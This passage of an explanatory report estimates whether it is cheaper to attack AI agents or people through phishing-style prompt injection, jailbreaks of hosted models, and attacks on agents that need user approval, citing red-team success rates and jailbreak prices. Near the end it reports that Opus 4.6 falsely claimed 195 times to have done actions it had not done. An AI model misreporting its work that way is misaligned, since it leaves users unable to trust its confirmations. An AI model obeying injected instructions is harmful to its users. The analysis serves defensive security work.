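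The lower figure in each range is for the $300 attack. The last row uses injections that nobody had adapted to Fable 5.1. Costs range from 12 cents to $357, so there is no general answer to whether people or agents are cheaper to attack. Mass attacks aren't worthwhile against a robust agent, whatever its market share, or against an agent with a small share unless it is very easy to fool.

A low marginal cost c favours attacks on people. Spammers in the Storm study charged about $80 per million emails. If every email arrived, c would be 0.008 cents, and the $300 attack on the most gullible agent would beat attacking people only if 24% of recipients had that agent, instead of 5%. If only one email in 15,000 arrived, as in the researchers' Gmail accounts, each delivery would cost $1.20 and the development cost would hardly matter.

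The human rate is also uncertain. In a Reuters test described in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails written by chatbots. A click is often less serious than giving up a password, but a click also counts as obeying in AgentPhishing. If h is 11%, the 5% in the first row becomes 14%.

### One well-guarded target

An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets might target the chief executive or the executive's agent. The cost of either attack hardly matters for such a target. Writing a personalised email to the executive by hand takes about half an hour, or $17 at the US wage that Heiding's group used. He and colleagues needed about an hour to design each SEA scam for use against agents, which comes to $35 at the same wage, and 200 practice runs would add about $40. Paying a person to design the scam is still worthwhile, because scams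 designed by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set designed by a language model.

The attacker has to succeed before somebody notices. If each email to the executive has a 10% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack, the formula for detection gives the attacker a 53% chance. Lain's employees reported 9.4% of test emails, but nobody has measured either figure for executives.

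At the same detection rate, an agent could be far easier or far harder to compromise than a person, depending on how often each attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's trained attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1's coding product, which would give it a 93% chance of eventual success. At the 0.07% success rate measured on the fixed benchmark, the chance would be 0.7%.

Failed attempts on an agent may also be easier or harder to detect than failed attempts on a person. The easier target is the one with fewer detected failures per success, d(1 − p)/p. The table shows where the agent and the executive are equally easy by this measure.

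| Chance that a failed attempt on the agent is noticed | Success rate at which the agent is as easy as the executive |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 36% |

An unmonitored agent that resists almost 99% of attempts is still as good a target as an executive who resists 90%. A company that monitors its agents closely can use much less resistant ones.

These figures assume that the attack reaches the agent. The attacker has to know or guess which agent the executive uses and get a message to it, and the agent needs permission to open the right files. If the chance of all this is below 53%, the executive is the better target even if the agent always falls for the attack. A company can therefore protect an executive's secrets by denying the agent access to them, without making the agent harder to deceive.

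AI may also make the executive easier to deceive. In the romance scam trial by Gressel and colleagues, 20 of 22 volunteers could tell which partner was an AI, but only after the researchers told them that one was.

### Expert help for a crime

In the third situation, the attacker wants knowledge or skilled work, such as help breaking into a company's network, and can either jailbreak a hosted model or corrupt a human expert. The attacker can use one working jailbreak to get answers to many questions, so its cost is mostly fixed, while the cost of an expert rises with every hour of work.

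FAR.AI modelled the jailbreak prices below from measured success rates and left out labour. The expert's rate of $62 an hour is an assumption, taken from what Heiding's group implicitly paid for software development, and a corrupt expert would surely charge more.

| Model | Price of a universal jailbreak | Hours of expert help for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102–$206 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307–$581 | 5–9 |
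| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | at least $14,200 | at least 229 |

If Grok or Gemini can do the job, the model is cheaper than a willing expert for anything longer than about a day's work. If only the best-defended models are good enough, the expert is cheaper for the first 229 hours, or nearly six working weeks, though a better search method than FAR.AI's might cost less. The attacker's choice of model can therefore change whether the model or the expert is cheaper, even if no model becomes easier or harder to jailbreak.

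Willing experts are hard to find, though, and asking is dangerous. Suppose that one expert in ten agrees and that one refusal in ten is reported to the police. The criminal faces 0.9 reports on average for every expert recruited. Forty hours of help would cost $2,480 in pay, but the expert becomes more expensive than a $14,200 jailbreak if each report costs the criminal more than about $13,000. Most criminals would put the loss far higher, since a report could mean prison. By contrast, a provider that detects a jailbreaker usually just closes the account.

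Using a human expert is therefore cheaper than jailbreaking a model mainly for criminals who already have an expert, such as a gang with a skilled member. For a criminal without one, even an expensive jailbreak is probably cheaper than recruitment. An expert can, however, notice mistakes that someone relying on a jailbroken model might miss.

### When the agent must ask first

Many agents ask their user before they pay a bill or send a file. In theory, the attacker must then deceive both the agent and the user. If an attack gets the agent to propose a harmful action half the time, and the user is fooled as often as the employees in Lain's study were by a phishing email (4.14%), the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.0414, or about 2%. The attacker would need 48 attempts on average instead of two.

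But the user is judging a request from a tool they chose, about a task they assigned, rather than an email from a stranger. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic work, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others.

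The next table treats everyone who noticed nothing as someone who would have approved the action.

| How the user treats the agent's proposals | Harmful proposals approved | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | – | 2 |
| Work with a notice at the start | 91% | 2.2 |
| Work with interrupting alerts | 75% | 2.7 |
| As sceptical as an employee reading a phishing email | 4% | 48 |

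On these figures, users mostly approve what the agent proposes, so requiring their approval adds little to the attacker's costs. In the mass campaign, with a $300 attack, deceiving the agent that was easiest to deceive cost 12 cents, half as much as deceiving a person. The two costs would be equal if users rejected 49% of harmful proposals. Even with the alerts, only about half that percentage of users noticed something.

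This evidence is rough because noticing something odd is different from refusing a payment. Li and colleagues also give inconsistent sizes for the groups that saw each warning. Their alerts appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, which a real product would have to detect first.

A smaller study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. On websites with dark patterns, 22 people did half of 16 tasks alone and the other half while supervising an agent, OpenAI's Operator. Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. Supervision raised avoidance with ten designs, made no difference with four and lowered it with two. The paper's text gives the number of tasks where supervision helped as 14 of 16, which its own results don't support.

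The supervisors noticed few dark patterns, slightly fewer than people working alone did, because they looked only at what the agent had selected. But they avoided more, because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping was easy in the experiment, where they were watching a recording and had nothing to lose. Someone who needs a flight booked might let the agent continue.

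Tang and colleagues also found that people nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. How much this protects them depends on the information in the request. If the agent writes the explanation itself, an attacker who deceives the agent also deceives the user. The explanation may also include checks that never happened. In SEA's 160 Chinese tasks, He and colleagues counted 195 times that Opus 4.6 claimed to have done something it had not done, such as calling the police.

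The user has a better chance of catching a fraudulent payment if ordinary software fills in the confirmation screen with the actual payee, the amount and the email that prompted the payment. The attacker then needs a story that also convinces a person who can see those details. When the target is well guarded, the user also learns from a refusal that someone is attacking the agent. In a mass campaign, the attacker moves on to the next inbox after a refusal.
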